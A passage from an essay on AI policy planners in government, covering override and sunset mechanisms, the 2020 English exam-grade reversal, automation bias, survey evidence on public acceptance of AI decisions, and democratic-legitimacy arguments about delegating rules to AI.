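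Governments have not used these powers. Salib and Skinner (2020), in *Executive Override of Central Banks*, report that no British government had ever used one, and the R Street Institute's *Central Bank Independence* reports the same for Canada. New Zealand's ministers never formally invoked an earlier power of direction, dating from 1939. But according to a Reserve Bank of New Zealand history (2012), the possibility of a direction, together with the government's power to make regulations, was enough to keep monetary policy under government control. Reddell (2015) writes that Australia's central bank likewise "ultimately did as it was told", although no government there had used its formal override. An unused override is therefore consistent with either an independent central bank or an obedient one, as Lohmann's model would lead us to expect.

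Salib and Skinner suggest that a narrow, public override may protect a central bank better than the American system, in which presidents have no such power over interest rates and apply pressure informally. Under a British-style law, a governor can tell a minister to put any demand in writing. The law also protects the minister, who can tell angry members of parliament that the decision belongs to the bank.

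An override can also be too damaging to use when a government most wants it. During the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's finance minister, Alistair Darling, asked whether he could use an older, broader power to direct the Bank of England's emergency lending. His officials thought it might be legal, but he feared that a public row with the governor would be disastrous in the middle of a crisis. The Bank of Canada has said that a directive would most likely lead its governor to resign.

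Canada's law grew out of an open conflict in 1961, when the government tried to remove the governor, James Coyne, with a bill declaring his job vacant. The Senate blocked the bill, but Coyne resigned anyway, and his successor took the job on condition that the government clarify who had the final say. Ambler, Kronick and Koeppl (2025), in *Don’t Take It for Granted*, want to require the finance minister to introduce a motion in Parliament before issuing any directive. This would discourage misuse by giving the opposition a chance to question the directive and financial markets time to react. In taxation, however, advance notice of a new rate would give high earners time to move their income.

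### Rules that expire

A rule with a sunset clause lapses unless the legislature renews it, so no one has to call for its repeal. British income tax, for example, expires every April 5, and Parliament reimposes it through an annual Finance Act. Renewal is a formality, since no government could do without its largest source of revenue.

Congress has also routinely renewed temporary provisions in American tax law. It created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it repeatedly before making it permanent in 2015. It gave the large tax cuts of 2001 and 2017 expiry dates mainly to satisfy budget rules, then made most of the cuts permanent in 2013 and 2025 respectively. By then taxpayers had planned around the lower rates, and any legislator who let them lapse could expect blame for a tax increase.

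Expiry has sometimes led to real change. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress passed surveillance powers, 16 of which were due to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 permanent in 2006. One of the others let the government collect business records, and Congress narrowed it in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that officials had used it to gather Americans' phone records in bulk. That power lapsed in 2020 when the two chambers could not agree on renewal. The expiry date forced a vote, but legislators narrowed the power only after they learned how officials had used it.

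Reviews also need staff and time. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey of American states found that 36 had adopted sunset laws for their agencies and that about a third of those states had since repealed or suspended them. Texas, which has a permanent commission with its own staff to examine each agency before it expires, has abolished dozens of agencies.

A renewal vote can involve little scrutiny. In September 2020 the House of Commons debated Britain's emergency coronavirus law for 90 minutes and renewed it by 330 votes to 24, and MPs could not keep some powers and drop others. Legislators would probably face the same all-or-nothing vote on a planner's tax schedule, because its rates depend on one another. Parliament could make expiry more useful by requiring the current schedule to be compared again with rejected ones before each vote, and by naming an older schedule to take effect if the current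 one is not renewed. Without a fallback, legislators would have to approve almost any schedule to keep revenue coming in.

### Review triggers and limits on change

An expiry date may fall years after a rule has stopped working, whereas a review trigger depends on the data. If a planner's simulator covered unemployment rates between 3 and 8 percent, the law could require a review as soon as unemployment reached 9 percent. Trott and colleagues trained a pandemic policy that loosened restrictions over time regardless of conditions. A vaccine delay could have triggered a review of that policy.

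Hofweber and colleagues argue that reopening an ordinary regulation takes so much effort that it is usually well-funded groups that manage it. Their proposed system would flag an outdated rule and suggest a replacement with little effort. The people who set the trigger for flagging a rule would still have to choose what to measure. If unemployment and inflation had separate triggers, neither would flag the rule while both figures stayed within their usual ranges, even if the simulator had never covered that combination of values.

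Triggers also raise false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money automatically once the three-month average of US unemployment rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year, a pattern that had reliably marked the start of recessions. The indicator crossed that threshold in July 2024, partly because immigration had enlarged the workforce, and no recession followed. A false alarm that changes taxes automatically could cost billions, whereas one that starts a review takes up a few weeks of some officials' time.

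A legislature can also limit how far a rule may move at each revision. Zhang and colleagues include such a limit in Social Environment Design, their framework for voting on a planner's goal:

D(φ₀, φ) ≤ δ

Here φ₀ is the starting rule, φ is the new one, D measures the distance between them, and δ is the largest distance allowed. The paper leaves this limit out of its orchard example, so it has not shown how the limit affects a planner's performance.

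The effect of δ depends on the choice of φ₀. Suppose a tax rate starts at 40 percent and δ is two percentage points. If φ₀ is always last year's rule, people have time to adjust, but the rate could reach 60 percent in ten years, and δ doesn't limit where it ends up. If φ₀ remains the rule that parliament first approved, the planner must keep the rate between 38 and 42 percent, even after the economy has changed.

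Choosing how to measure the distance D also involves a value judgment. Under the schedule that taxes income between £39,000 and £160,000 at 43 percent, raising that rate by two points would cost the nurse on £50,000 another £220 a year and the surgeon on £200,000 another £2,420. A limit on rates treats this as one small change. A limit of £1,000 on the increase in anyone's bill would block it but allow a change that took £900 more from every nurse, which most people would find harder to defend. Any limit tight enough to prevent sudden mistakes will also slow the response to a crisis, so it needs an override of its own.

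### Waiting periods in blockchain code

Some financial services run on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls, and let their users vote on changes to the code. A waiting period usually follows the vote so that people can inspect the change or withdraw their money before it takes effect. These services give unusually clear evidence about amendment procedures because the code enforces the procedure exactly and anyone can see the result.

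Compound, a lending service, rewards its users with a token called COMP. In September 2021 COMP holders approved a change to how the code calculated rewards. A mistake in the new code let some users claim far more than they had earned. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, warned that up to 280,000 tokens, worth more than $80 million, were at risk. Nobody could switch off the payments, because every change had to go through two days of review, three days of voting and two days of waiting. On October 3, before a correction could take effect, someone activated a function that moved about 200,000 more tokens into the faulty part of the system.

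Shortening the procedure brings a different danger, that an attacker can push through a harmful change. Beanstalk, another blockchain service, let a two-thirds majority pass emergency changes after one day. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds, used it to get the necessary votes, and approved a proposal that drained the system's funds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million.

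The power to pause a rule but not rewrite it would have helped Compound's users and been of little use to Beanstalk's attacker. A finance ministry could similarly let one official override a planner by restoring last year's tax rates for a month, but never by setting new ones.

### The 2020 exam grades

The best-known override of a government algorithm took place in England in August 2020. The pandemic had forced schools to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. On March 31 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the distribution of grades similar to earlier years. A minister had therefore chosen and published the objective of Ofqual's grading algorithm.

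Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in every subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's algorithm ignored the estimated grades and used only the ranking. It used the school's results from the previous three years to decide which grades to give the school, adjusted them for the current students' earlier exam results, and assigned them in rank order. An outstanding student at a school with a weak record could miss the top grade because nobody there had recently earned one. Very small classes kept their teachers' more generous grades, and private schools had more of these classes.

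Scotland had used a similar method and abandoned it on August 11, restoring about 125,000 lowered results. England published its grades two days later. The algorithm had lowered 39.1 percent of teachers' estimates, and students protested outside the Department for Education. On August 15 Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and withdrew them within hours. Williamson ruled out a reversal that weekend, but on August 17 he and Ofqual gave every student the higher of the teacher's estimate and the algorithm's grade.

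The override raised the share of grades at A or A* from 27.6 to 38.1 percent, compared with 25.2 percent in 2019. Universities had already filled many places and now had to honor offers to thousands more students. The override corrected individual injustices, but ministers gave up the goal of keeping grades comparable from year to year because they had prepared no other way to meet it.

In Lohmann's terms, the minister gave in once keeping the rule had become more damaging than dropping it. Scotland's reversal had made that more likely by showing English students that a government would back down. England could change course in four days because teachers had already submitted a complete set of grades. A tax authority that had relied on a planner for ten years might have no similar alternative ready.

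### Deference, lost skills and expected overrides

An official with the power to override may not notice when to use it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded to 97 percent of the important events. Students with a usually reliable aid had the same instruments but often didn't check them, and they responded to only 59 percent of the events that the aid failed to report.

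People are better at overriding wrong recommendations when they have information of their own. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied child welfare workers in Pennsylvania whose software sometimes displayed the wrong risk score because of a technical fault. They report that the workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores. The workers had spoken to callers and could read the case files. An official who sees only a planner's seven tax rates has no comparable way to recognize a mistake.

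Experts who rely on AI can also lose skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomized trial, so other changes between the two periods may explain part of the drop. Tax ministries could guard against the same decline by having economists design a complete tax schedule without the planner every few years. Parliament would then have an up-to-date fallback, and the economists would keep the knowledge they need to question the planner.

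People also change their behavior when they expect an override. In Obstfeld's model, a government promises to keep its exchange rate fixed but can devalue the currency at a political cost. Workers who expect a devaluation demand higher wages to protect themselves, which threatens jobs and gives the government a reason to devalue. In one of his examples, the chance of devaluation in any period can be either 13.5 percent or 44.6 percent at the same political cost, depending only on what people expect. A permanently fixed exchange rate would be worse than the first outcome but better than the second.

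High earners can respond to taxes in the same way. When Britain announced a 50 percent top rate from April 2010, they moved an estimated £16 billion to £18 billion of income into the year before it took effect. If they expect a minister to overrule a high rate soon, they can postpone their bonuses. The resulting revenue shortfall then becomes an argument for the override. A planner that learned from that year's data would mistake the delay for a lasting response and also recommend a lower rate.

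### When retraining amends the rule

Retraining an AI planner can change the law even if no one overrides the planner. If parliament enacts whatever tax schedule the planner computes, and engineers retrain it every year on new data, each retraining may alter millions of tax bills. In the AI Economist, separate training runs with identical settings produced somewhat different schedules, so tax rates could change even in a year when the economy had not.

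Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) warns that programmers can make policy without the public procedure that the law requires for new rules. In Colorado, for example, programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron argues that agencies should not automate a policy that has not gone through that procedure. For an AI planner, this would mean a public process whenever retraining changed what people owed.

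If every retraining required a vote, officials might leave a known mistake in place to avoid the trouble. The EU's AI Act offers a compromise. The maker of a high-risk system that keeps learning can describe the expected changes in advance, and only substantial changes outside that description need a new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar policy for medical devices. Both concern product safety, but a parliament could similarly approve yearly retraining in advance, within stated limits.

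It is harder to decide which changes should go beyond those limits. Meade's chapter on central bank law, *Political framework and legal status*, recommends against putting details such as a numerical inflation target even into an ordinary statute, because economists' understanding changes. The law can instead specify who sets the number, what they must consider and how long it lasts. Applying this advice to a planner would suggest that parliament should vote on the objective and leave the simulator's settings to officials. Parliament would then control only part of the decision on the top tax rate, because the assumed elasticity of top incomes, which is a simulator setting, can change the best rate as much as the objective's weight on top earners can.

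A better test of whether a change needs a vote is how much it alters people's taxes. The United States has adjusted its tax brackets for inflation automatically since 1985, under a formula that Congress passed in 1981, and few people think each year's adjustment needs a vote. Switching the formula in 2017 to a price index that usually rises more slowly took an act of Congress. Official forecasters expected the switch to raise about $134 billion over ten years, even though it looked like a statistical correction.

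A parliament could likewise let a retrained model's tax schedule take effect without a vote if no income group's average tax bill changed by more than, say, half a percent. New objectives, new kinds of tax and larger changes would need approval. The limit should apply to the change from the last schedule that parliament voted on. Otherwise, a ministry could spread a 5 percent tax increase over ten retrainings without a vote.

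## Whether people accept rules made by AI

Even if parliament approves a tax schedule, people can resent it because an AI designed it. The Democratic AI experiments can't measure that resentment because Koster and colleagues did not tell the players that an AI was involved. Measuring it requires surveys and experiments in which people know about the AI's role.

### An AI that divides a budget

*Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports the experiment closest to a planner's job. In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel read about how the EU divides its annual budget among policy areas. One group read that politicians decide, another that an AI decides alone, and a third that an AI makes suggestions and politicians pass them. Every group saw the same pie chart of the budget, so they differed only in what they had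 read about who decided.

The participants then gave ratings from 1 to 5. For input legitimacy, they rated how much say people like them had. For throughput legitimacy, they rated how fair, satisfactory and appropriate the process was. Output legitimacy had two measures: whether the process would achieve goals such as protecting the environment, and whether participants agreed with the decision. The table shows how far each arrangement scored above or below politicians deciding alone.

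| Rating | AI alone | AI suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| People's say (input) | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Quality of the process (throughput) | −0.35 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Achieving the goals (output) | −0.22 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Agreement with the decision (output) | −0.35 | +0.03 (not significant) |

Starke and Lünich expected the AI to score higher than politicians on achieving goals, but it scored lower. This counts against the hope that good results will win people over to an AI planner. However, participants were told only that the AI would use all available data to deliver optimal results, not what "optimal" meant. A ministry that published its planner's objective might get a better response. The panel was also made up of volunteers and was better educated than the German population.

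*With AI through the energy crisis*, a follow-up by Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), surveyed a more representative sample of 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022 about a decision on where to build wind turbines. In one version an AI proposed the sites, and in the other a citizens' council did. A regional authority made the final decision in both. The AI version scored 0.23 points lower, again out of 5, on how much say people had, and about the same on the other three measures. Ordinary planning rarely involves a citizens' council, so the AI might have matched the usual procedure on all four.

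That study had no group in which the AI decided alone, but other studies support the earlier result. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked people about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People rated decisions that combined a machine's predictions with a lot of human involvement as the fairest, and decisions left entirely to the machine as the least fair. *AI in parliament* (2025) reports surveys in Britain and Japan, where people were open to politicians using AI as a tool but strongly resisted letting it decide in place of politicians.

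The most consistent finding in this research is that people prefer mixed arrangements to AI alone, but this preference would be easy to exploit. Participants in the budget and wind power studies read that officials approve the AI's proposals, but not how often officials reject them. A minister who signed whatever the AI proposed might therefore win as much approval as one who checked each proposal carefully.

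### Taxes, benefits and the feeling of losing control

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) studied how people react to learning about the drawbacks of AI. Their 1,198 British participants each read three short texts, about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail. Some texts described officials doing the work, and others described an AI doing it with clear benefits. A third kind added a paragraph about one drawback: that the government would come to depend on the AI and lose its own skills, that nobody could fully see how the AI reached its decisions, or that people might be unable to challenge those decisions.

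When the text mentioned only benefits, trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but the feeling of losing control over government also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the text also mentioned any of the drawbacks, that feeling reached about 5.4, and trust fell below its level for officials working without AI. Between 66 and 71 percent of the participants who read about a drawback wanted the government to use less AI.

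Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which AI's efficiency first wins it support and its wider use then makes people aware of its drawbacks. The experiment shows that a paragraph about drawbacks can outweigh a description of benefits. It doesn't show that AI is worse in this respect than human officials, who can also be opaque and hard to challenge, because nobody read a matching paragraph about them. The texts were also about handling individual cases, and people may feel differently about an AI that helps set tax rates.

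### Good reasons and empty ones

Explanations make automated decisions more acceptable, at least when they concern a person's own case. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 Germans three official refusals: to move an asylum seeker closer to his sister, to give a child a daycare place, and to admit a student to a master's program. Some letters had an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated.

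When refusals gave no reason, people rated automated ones 0.58 points less fair than human ones on a seven-point scale. Giving a specific reason, such as a lack of free places at the chosen daycare centers, raised the rating of automated refusals by 1.22 points and of human refusals by 0.82, which narrowed the gap to about 0.2 points. An automated refusal with a specific reason therefore scored about 0.6 points higher than a human refusal without one. For a ministry worried about its image, giving reasons may matter more than having a person issue the refusal.

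Some letters said only that the office had followed the applicable regulations. Although this gave recipients no specific reason for the decision, it raised the fairness rating of automated refusals by 0.30 points. Specific reasons raised it four times as much.

None of this tests an explanation of a whole tax schedule, which is what the nurse wants. In an experiment by Fulay (2026), reported in *AI and Collective Decisions*, all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored a display of other people's experiences with the issue, collected by an AI interviewer, saw the decisions as more legitimate. The nurse might likewise find the schedule easier to accept after hearing from people it helps. But the AI in this experiment gathered stories and predicted support for policies, and did not design a rule.

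### What people get out of the rule

Approval of a redistribution rule also depends on who gains from it. In an experiment reported in *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), more than 200 people in Britain and Germany earned money and then chose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute it. Over 60 percent chose the algorithm, and fear of human bias did not explain their choice. But when they rated the decisions afterwards, they were happier with those made by people.

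The preference for the algorithm does not necessarily contradict the budget experiment, because the human alternatives were different. Choosing an AI over elected politicians gives up democratic control, but choosing the algorithm over a stranger in an online game does not, since the stranger has no mandate from voters.

Participants' ratings depended mainly on how much money they got and their own ideas of fairness. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022), they considered a decision fair if it followed some principle of fairness, even one they did not share, and reacted very negatively if it followed none. A tax schedule that takes more of a nurse's next pound than of a surgeon's could easily provoke that reaction, unless the ministry can show that it serves a recognizable goal.

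The results of Democratic AI are also consistent with an influence of self-interest, since players mostly voted for the rule they expected to pay them more. The size of this effect for a real tax is uncertain. The budget experiment held the outcome constant, and Henning and Langenbach studied only refusals, so neither study shows whether people who gain from an AI's decision object less to the AI.

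### Whether distrust of politicians helps AI

Supporters of AI in government often expect it to appeal to people who have given up on politicians. The Jakarta Post (2026) uses two surveys to link political dissatisfaction with support for AI. About two-thirds of adults in France and the United States wanted major changes to their political system in a 2020 survey, and 51 percent of Europeans favored replacing some members of parliament with AI in a poll by Spain's IE University. Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians* (2026), an essay by a philosopher at IE University, dates the university's poll to 2021 and adds that support was higher in China and lower in the United States.

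Two separate surveys can't show that the people who distrust politicians are the ones who want AI, but Lünich and colleagues measured trust and ratings in the same people. Those who trusted politicians less rated the decision process lower both with and without AI. In the budget experiment, participants gave the existing EU process only 1.90 out of 5 for how much say it gives people, and they thought the AI would give them even less. People who are unhappy with their government may therefore be unhappy with its AI too, but neither study measured whether distrustful people would prefer an AI that replaced politicians.

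The 51 percent figure also depends on the wording of the question. Starke and Lünich cite a 2019 survey in which 25 percent of Europeans said they would let an AI make important decisions about running their country. The share was 43 percent in the Netherlands and 19 percent in Portugal. Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey in which only about 15 percent favored using AI in political decisions. Some of those who told IE University they would replace a few members of parliament may have been expressing dissatisfaction with politicians rather than support for AI.

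Views differ by occupation as well as by country. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a survey of 142 countries that found a marked divide between East and West. Support for AI decision-making was 47 percent among business and government executives and 35 percent among manufacturing and service workers. The people most likely to commission an AI planner may therefore overestimate how welcome it would be to those living under its rules.

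### Imagined decisions and changing familiarity

Most of these studies asked people to imagine a decision, so nobody lost a daycare place or paid a higher tax. People may object more or less when their own money is at stake. Only Chugunova and Luhan let participants' choices affect what they earned, but the sums were small and participants had at most an afternoon to get to know the rule.

Much of the evidence is also old for such a fast-changing technology. The budget and wind power experiments, the IE University poll and the first version of Chugunova and Luhan's study all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Many participants had probably never knowingly used an AI to write or reason. Regular use since then may have made AI seem ordinary or taught people to expect its mistakes. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to opinion in 2026. The preference for AI that assists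 over AI that decides looks more durable, since it appeared again in the British and Japanese surveys several years later.

### From acceptance to legitimacy

Suppose a reliable poll shows that 70 percent of taxpayers accept an AI planner's tax schedule. This establishes perceived legitimacy. Concluding that the government has a right to impose the schedule requires a further premise, such as that a rule is legitimate whenever most of the people it binds accept it.

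Public acceptance is not enough to make a rule legitimate. If it were, an office could make its refusals more legitimate by adding an empty phrase about regulations, and a government could acquire the right to impose a tax through a good advertising campaign. Engel points out that governments have always managed public perceptions and could use AI to personalize their messages.

A more plausible premise is that acceptance counts toward a rule's legitimacy when people know how the rule was made and have a real chance to reject it. Support from people who have heard only about the benefits of AI would not meet this condition, and the British experiment suggests that such support can disappear once they read about the drawbacks. Even if 70 percent of people are well informed and accept a rule, their acceptance does not give the other 30 percent a reason to obey it. That reason has to come from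 something else, such as the authority of an elected parliament.

Some theories of legitimacy give opinion polls little weight. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* argues from an account of political authority that handing certain kinds of decisions to AI would damage legitimacy, and a favorable poll would not refute that argument. The EU's low score of 1.90 for how much say people have also doesn't prove that the EU has no right to pass a budget.

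### Why acceptance still matters

Tax systems depend on cooperation, so a ministry has a practical reason to care what people think of its AI planner. Engel draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which indicates that people obey the law largely because they feel officials and courts have treated them properly. Henning and Langenbach warn that people may refuse to comply with automated decisions they consider unfair, even if those decisions are more accurate than human ones.

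A small loss of cooperation could cancel a planner's gains. Suppose a new tax schedule would raise revenue from £100 billion to £102 billion if everyone paid in full. If resentment leads people to evade an additional 3 percent of what they owe, the government collects £98.9 billion, less than under the old schedule. The AI Economist could not have predicted this, because its simulated workers could not hide income or react to who had set their taxes.

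Economists could add evasion to the simulator, but they would have to guess how strongly it depends on people's view of the planner. These studies measured ratings and choices, and none checked whether people paid less tax because an AI had set it. The nearest evidence is Engel's laboratory experiment, in which participants paid their tax more honestly when they had more say over where it went. In a real tax system, the effect of people's views on evasion would probably be largest among the self-employed, who report their own income, and smallest among employees, whose employers deduct the tax before paying them.

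## Whether delegation weakens or strengthens democratic self-government

Some critics would object to an AI planner even if its tax schedule worked as promised and everyone paid willingly, because they fear that a country whose rules come from an optimizer no longer governs itself. Others think countries govern themselves badly now and that a planner could help them do it better.

### The argument from authorship

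Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that people who have to obey laws are free only if they also make those laws. Jürgen Habermas adapted the idea to large modern states in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). A nurse can't write the tax code, but she can see it as partly her own work if it came out of a public debate in which people like her could offer reasons and get answers. The same argument can be applied to rules designed by an AI planner.

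1. A law is democratic only if the people it binds can see themselves as its authors.

2. They can do so only if they could have weighed the reasons for and against the law before it took effect.

3. An optimizer supplies a law and a score, but no reasons that citizens could weigh.

4. People who live under an optimizer's laws are therefore subjects of those laws and not their authors.

Anyone who judges governments purely by results will reject the first premise. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), replies that a court could then mistreat witnesses whenever this led to more accurate verdicts. He also rejects judging by procedure alone, since a respectful process that predictably led to bad decisions would then be legitimate. He thinks both matter. On this view, the loss of authorship counts against delegation, but good enough results could outweigh it.

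The second premise is too strict if it means that citizens must have weighed the reasons, because few people read tax bills and no existing tax code would meet that standard. It is more plausible if the reasons only have to be available early enough for interested citizens to use them to change the result.

The third premise is true of an optimizer running by itself. But a government can publish the schedules its planner rejected and say why it prefers the winner, and citizens then have something to weigh. Rousseau himself thought that a people might need an outsider of superior intelligence, the "Lawgiver", to draft its laws. The Lawgiver had no right to enact them, and only the people's vote could turn the drafts into law. (Rousseau would not have accepted a parliament's vote instead, since he thought that nobody could represent the people in making laws.)

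### Algocracy and blind deference

Danaher calls a system of government an algocracy if algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part in it. As an example of where this leads, he describes an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm stores each item wherever there is space. Very different products end up side by side, and workers can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. They know the purpose is efficiency but can't follow how the system achieves it. Danaher fears that governments will reach the same point gradually, by adopting one useful system after another.

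Danaher thinks people need to know more than a system's general purpose. A state that forces people to pay a tax owes them a chance to examine and challenge the factors behind the tax. Building systems that allow this is difficult because companies and governments keep algorithms secret, programmers often can't interpret what a machine has learned, and each new program interacts with many older ones.

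Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties that decision-makers owe the public. An algorithm does not seem to have such duties, which is a good reason to doubt that standards for human rulers apply directly to software. But a finance minister does owe taxpayers an explanation, so she cannot use this argument to excuse opacity.

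Danaher modeled his argument on David Estlund's critique of epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. Supporters of epistocracy argue that some policies are better than others, and that the people who are better at recognizing them should decide. Estlund's reply, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A financial adviser may know best how a client should invest, but still needs the client's permission to move the money. Similarly, a planner's high score may be a good reason for parliament to adopt the planner's schedule, but it gives nobody the right to impose that schedule without parliament's approval.

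The philosopher Cristina Lafont criticizes "shortcuts", proposals to improve political decisions by bypassing the public. Experts may well find a better policy, but they don't justify it to the people who have to comply, as *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* summarizes her view. Lafont writes in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy* that such proposals require citizens to defer blindly to other people's decisions, and so give up on self-government.

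In a passage quoted in Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), Lafont accepts that deference is not blind to the extent that citizens keep some control over the decision-makers. Her standard is therefore easier to meet than it first sounds, which matters because nobody has time to check every law. Whether an AI planner, which looks like an extreme shortcut, meets it depends mainly on how much control citizens have. A parliament has very little control over a tax schedule if it can repeal the schedule but can't tell whether it is working.

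### Who can use the planner

Control over the planner is also a source of power. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes AI as a technology that increases the power of whoever uses it, whether they want to spread power or concentrate it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that advanced AI could either give a state the means to watch and control everyone or make private organizations so capable that the state loses its legitimacy.

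The most capable models need enormous data centers, which few organizations can afford. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared future AI to "a country of geniuses in a data center". Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) asks whether the AI or the company that owns the data center would rule that country.

A tax planner needs far less computing power, and the more immediate danger is that only the finance ministry will be able to run it. An opposition party would then have to argue against a tested tax schedule without being able to test its own. Parliament could prevent this by giving every party and outside researchers the same planner and simulator the ministry uses.

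### The case for delegation

The authorship argument compares AI-designed rules with an ideal that existing laws seldom meet. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States. Proposals became policy about 18 percent of the time when one in five affluent Americans supported them, and about 45 percent of the time when four in five did. Once Gilens and Page took account of what affluent people and interest groups wanted, the views of average citizens made almost no difference. Critics point out that average citizens often get what they want because they agree with affluent citizens on most issues, but getting a law they happen to want does not mean they made the law themselves.

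A planner could reduce the influence of lobbying because it needs a written objective. A lobbyist can hide an exemption in a long tax bill, but the same exemption would stand out in a one-line formula. The lobbyist might instead argue that the simulator should assume a high elasticity of top incomes, so the advantage depends on how closely outsiders examine the simulator. Citizens could also compare many more options. Legislators usually choose between the government's bill and the existing law, whereas a planner could show them the best schedule under each party's priorities.

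In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), Henrik Skaug Sætra asks whether AI should make policy itself. He imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give the box their goals and constraints, and it returns policies that tests show to be much better than those of human experts, though nobody can work out how it does this.

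The argument for using the box has three premises. The first is that people should judge policies by their society's fundamental values, and that the first purpose of politics is to establish those values. The second is that society should adopt whichever policies best serve them. The third is that AI is better than people at finding those policies in some complex areas.

Sætra considers five objections to AI in government: people need politics to be satisfied, they won't accept a government they take no part in, machines can't be moral, their decisions are opaque, and nobody is accountable for those decisions. The replies mostly compare AI with existing governments. For example, few citizens take part in making policy now, and ministers already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Sætra reports that Danaher answers this kind of reply by arguing that an existing problem is no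 reason to accept a worse version of it.

Sætra's defense is also conditional. People must keep democratic control over the goals, a human council should supervise the AI, and the government needs a backup in case the AI fails. Sætra concedes that putting AI in power also gives power to the companies that build it, many of which want to maximize profit. The conclusion is reasonable if all the premises hold, but a finance ministry has only a planner that has done well in simulations, and citizens may disagree about its methods as much as about its goals. In the Pondering AI podcast interview *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, Sætra sounds more cautious and warns against going "all out" for technocracy.

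Citizens can have more or less control over the goals. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) defines six "Democracy Levels" by how much power an authority hands to a democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot to study an issue and reach a decision. The table applies the levels to a ministry that needs welfare weights for its planner.

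| Level | Who chooses the weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | The ministry alone |
| 1 | The ministry, after hearing an assembly's advice |
| 2 | The assembly, unless the ministry amends or vetoes its choice under rules fixed beforehand |
| 3 | The assembly, with no veto |
| 4 | The assembly, which meets automatically in certain circumstances, such as before each retraining |
| 5 | Democratic bodies that also control when and how people make such decisions |

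A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding an authority to decisions by people who are badly informed or unrepresentative. They place Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 because it regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts, although it was not designed to represent Meta's users. The levels also suit companies better than finance ministries, which already answer to an elected parliament. If a hundred people chosen by lot could bind a finance ministry, most voters might lose influence. Lafont objects to powerful assemblies because everyone else would have to defer to the people selected.

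### Tools that help people deliberate

AI can also help people discuss their goals without choosing a policy for them. The Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind researchers, works with groups of about five people. Each person writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts statements that the group might endorse, another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. The members then critique that statement, and the system revises it.

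*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, reports experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views moved closer together afterward. An online citizens' assembly that roughly matched the British population produced similar results.

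The experiments show that AI can summarize a disagreement in terms both sides accept, but the process falls short of the debate Habermas had in mind. Participants responded to drafts without talking to each other, and the system did not check their facts. The system was also optimized for approval, which a vague statement can win, since two people could both endorse "taxes should be fair" and still disagree about tax rates.

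*Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues, describes a method that keeps such disagreements visible. A language model writes several statements, and an algorithm selects a list that represents people in proportion to their numbers. If five statements must represent 100 people, a group of 20 who share a view should get a statement that reflects it. In a trial about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 Americans felt that the five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Ariel Procaccia proved that a version of the guarantee holds even when the language model's answers are only approximately right.

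A list of five statements could help a parliament decide which welfare functions to test, though it doesn't settle which statement should prevail. It could also make it harder for officials to leave out a view that a fifth of the public holds.

Some governments have tried similar tools. In March 2024 about 450 citizens in Taiwan discussed deceptive online content in small groups over video, with an automated moderator, and that July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with new duties for advertising platforms. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them. More than half of the ideas won at least 80 percent agreement. Google's AI helped sort and summarize the results.

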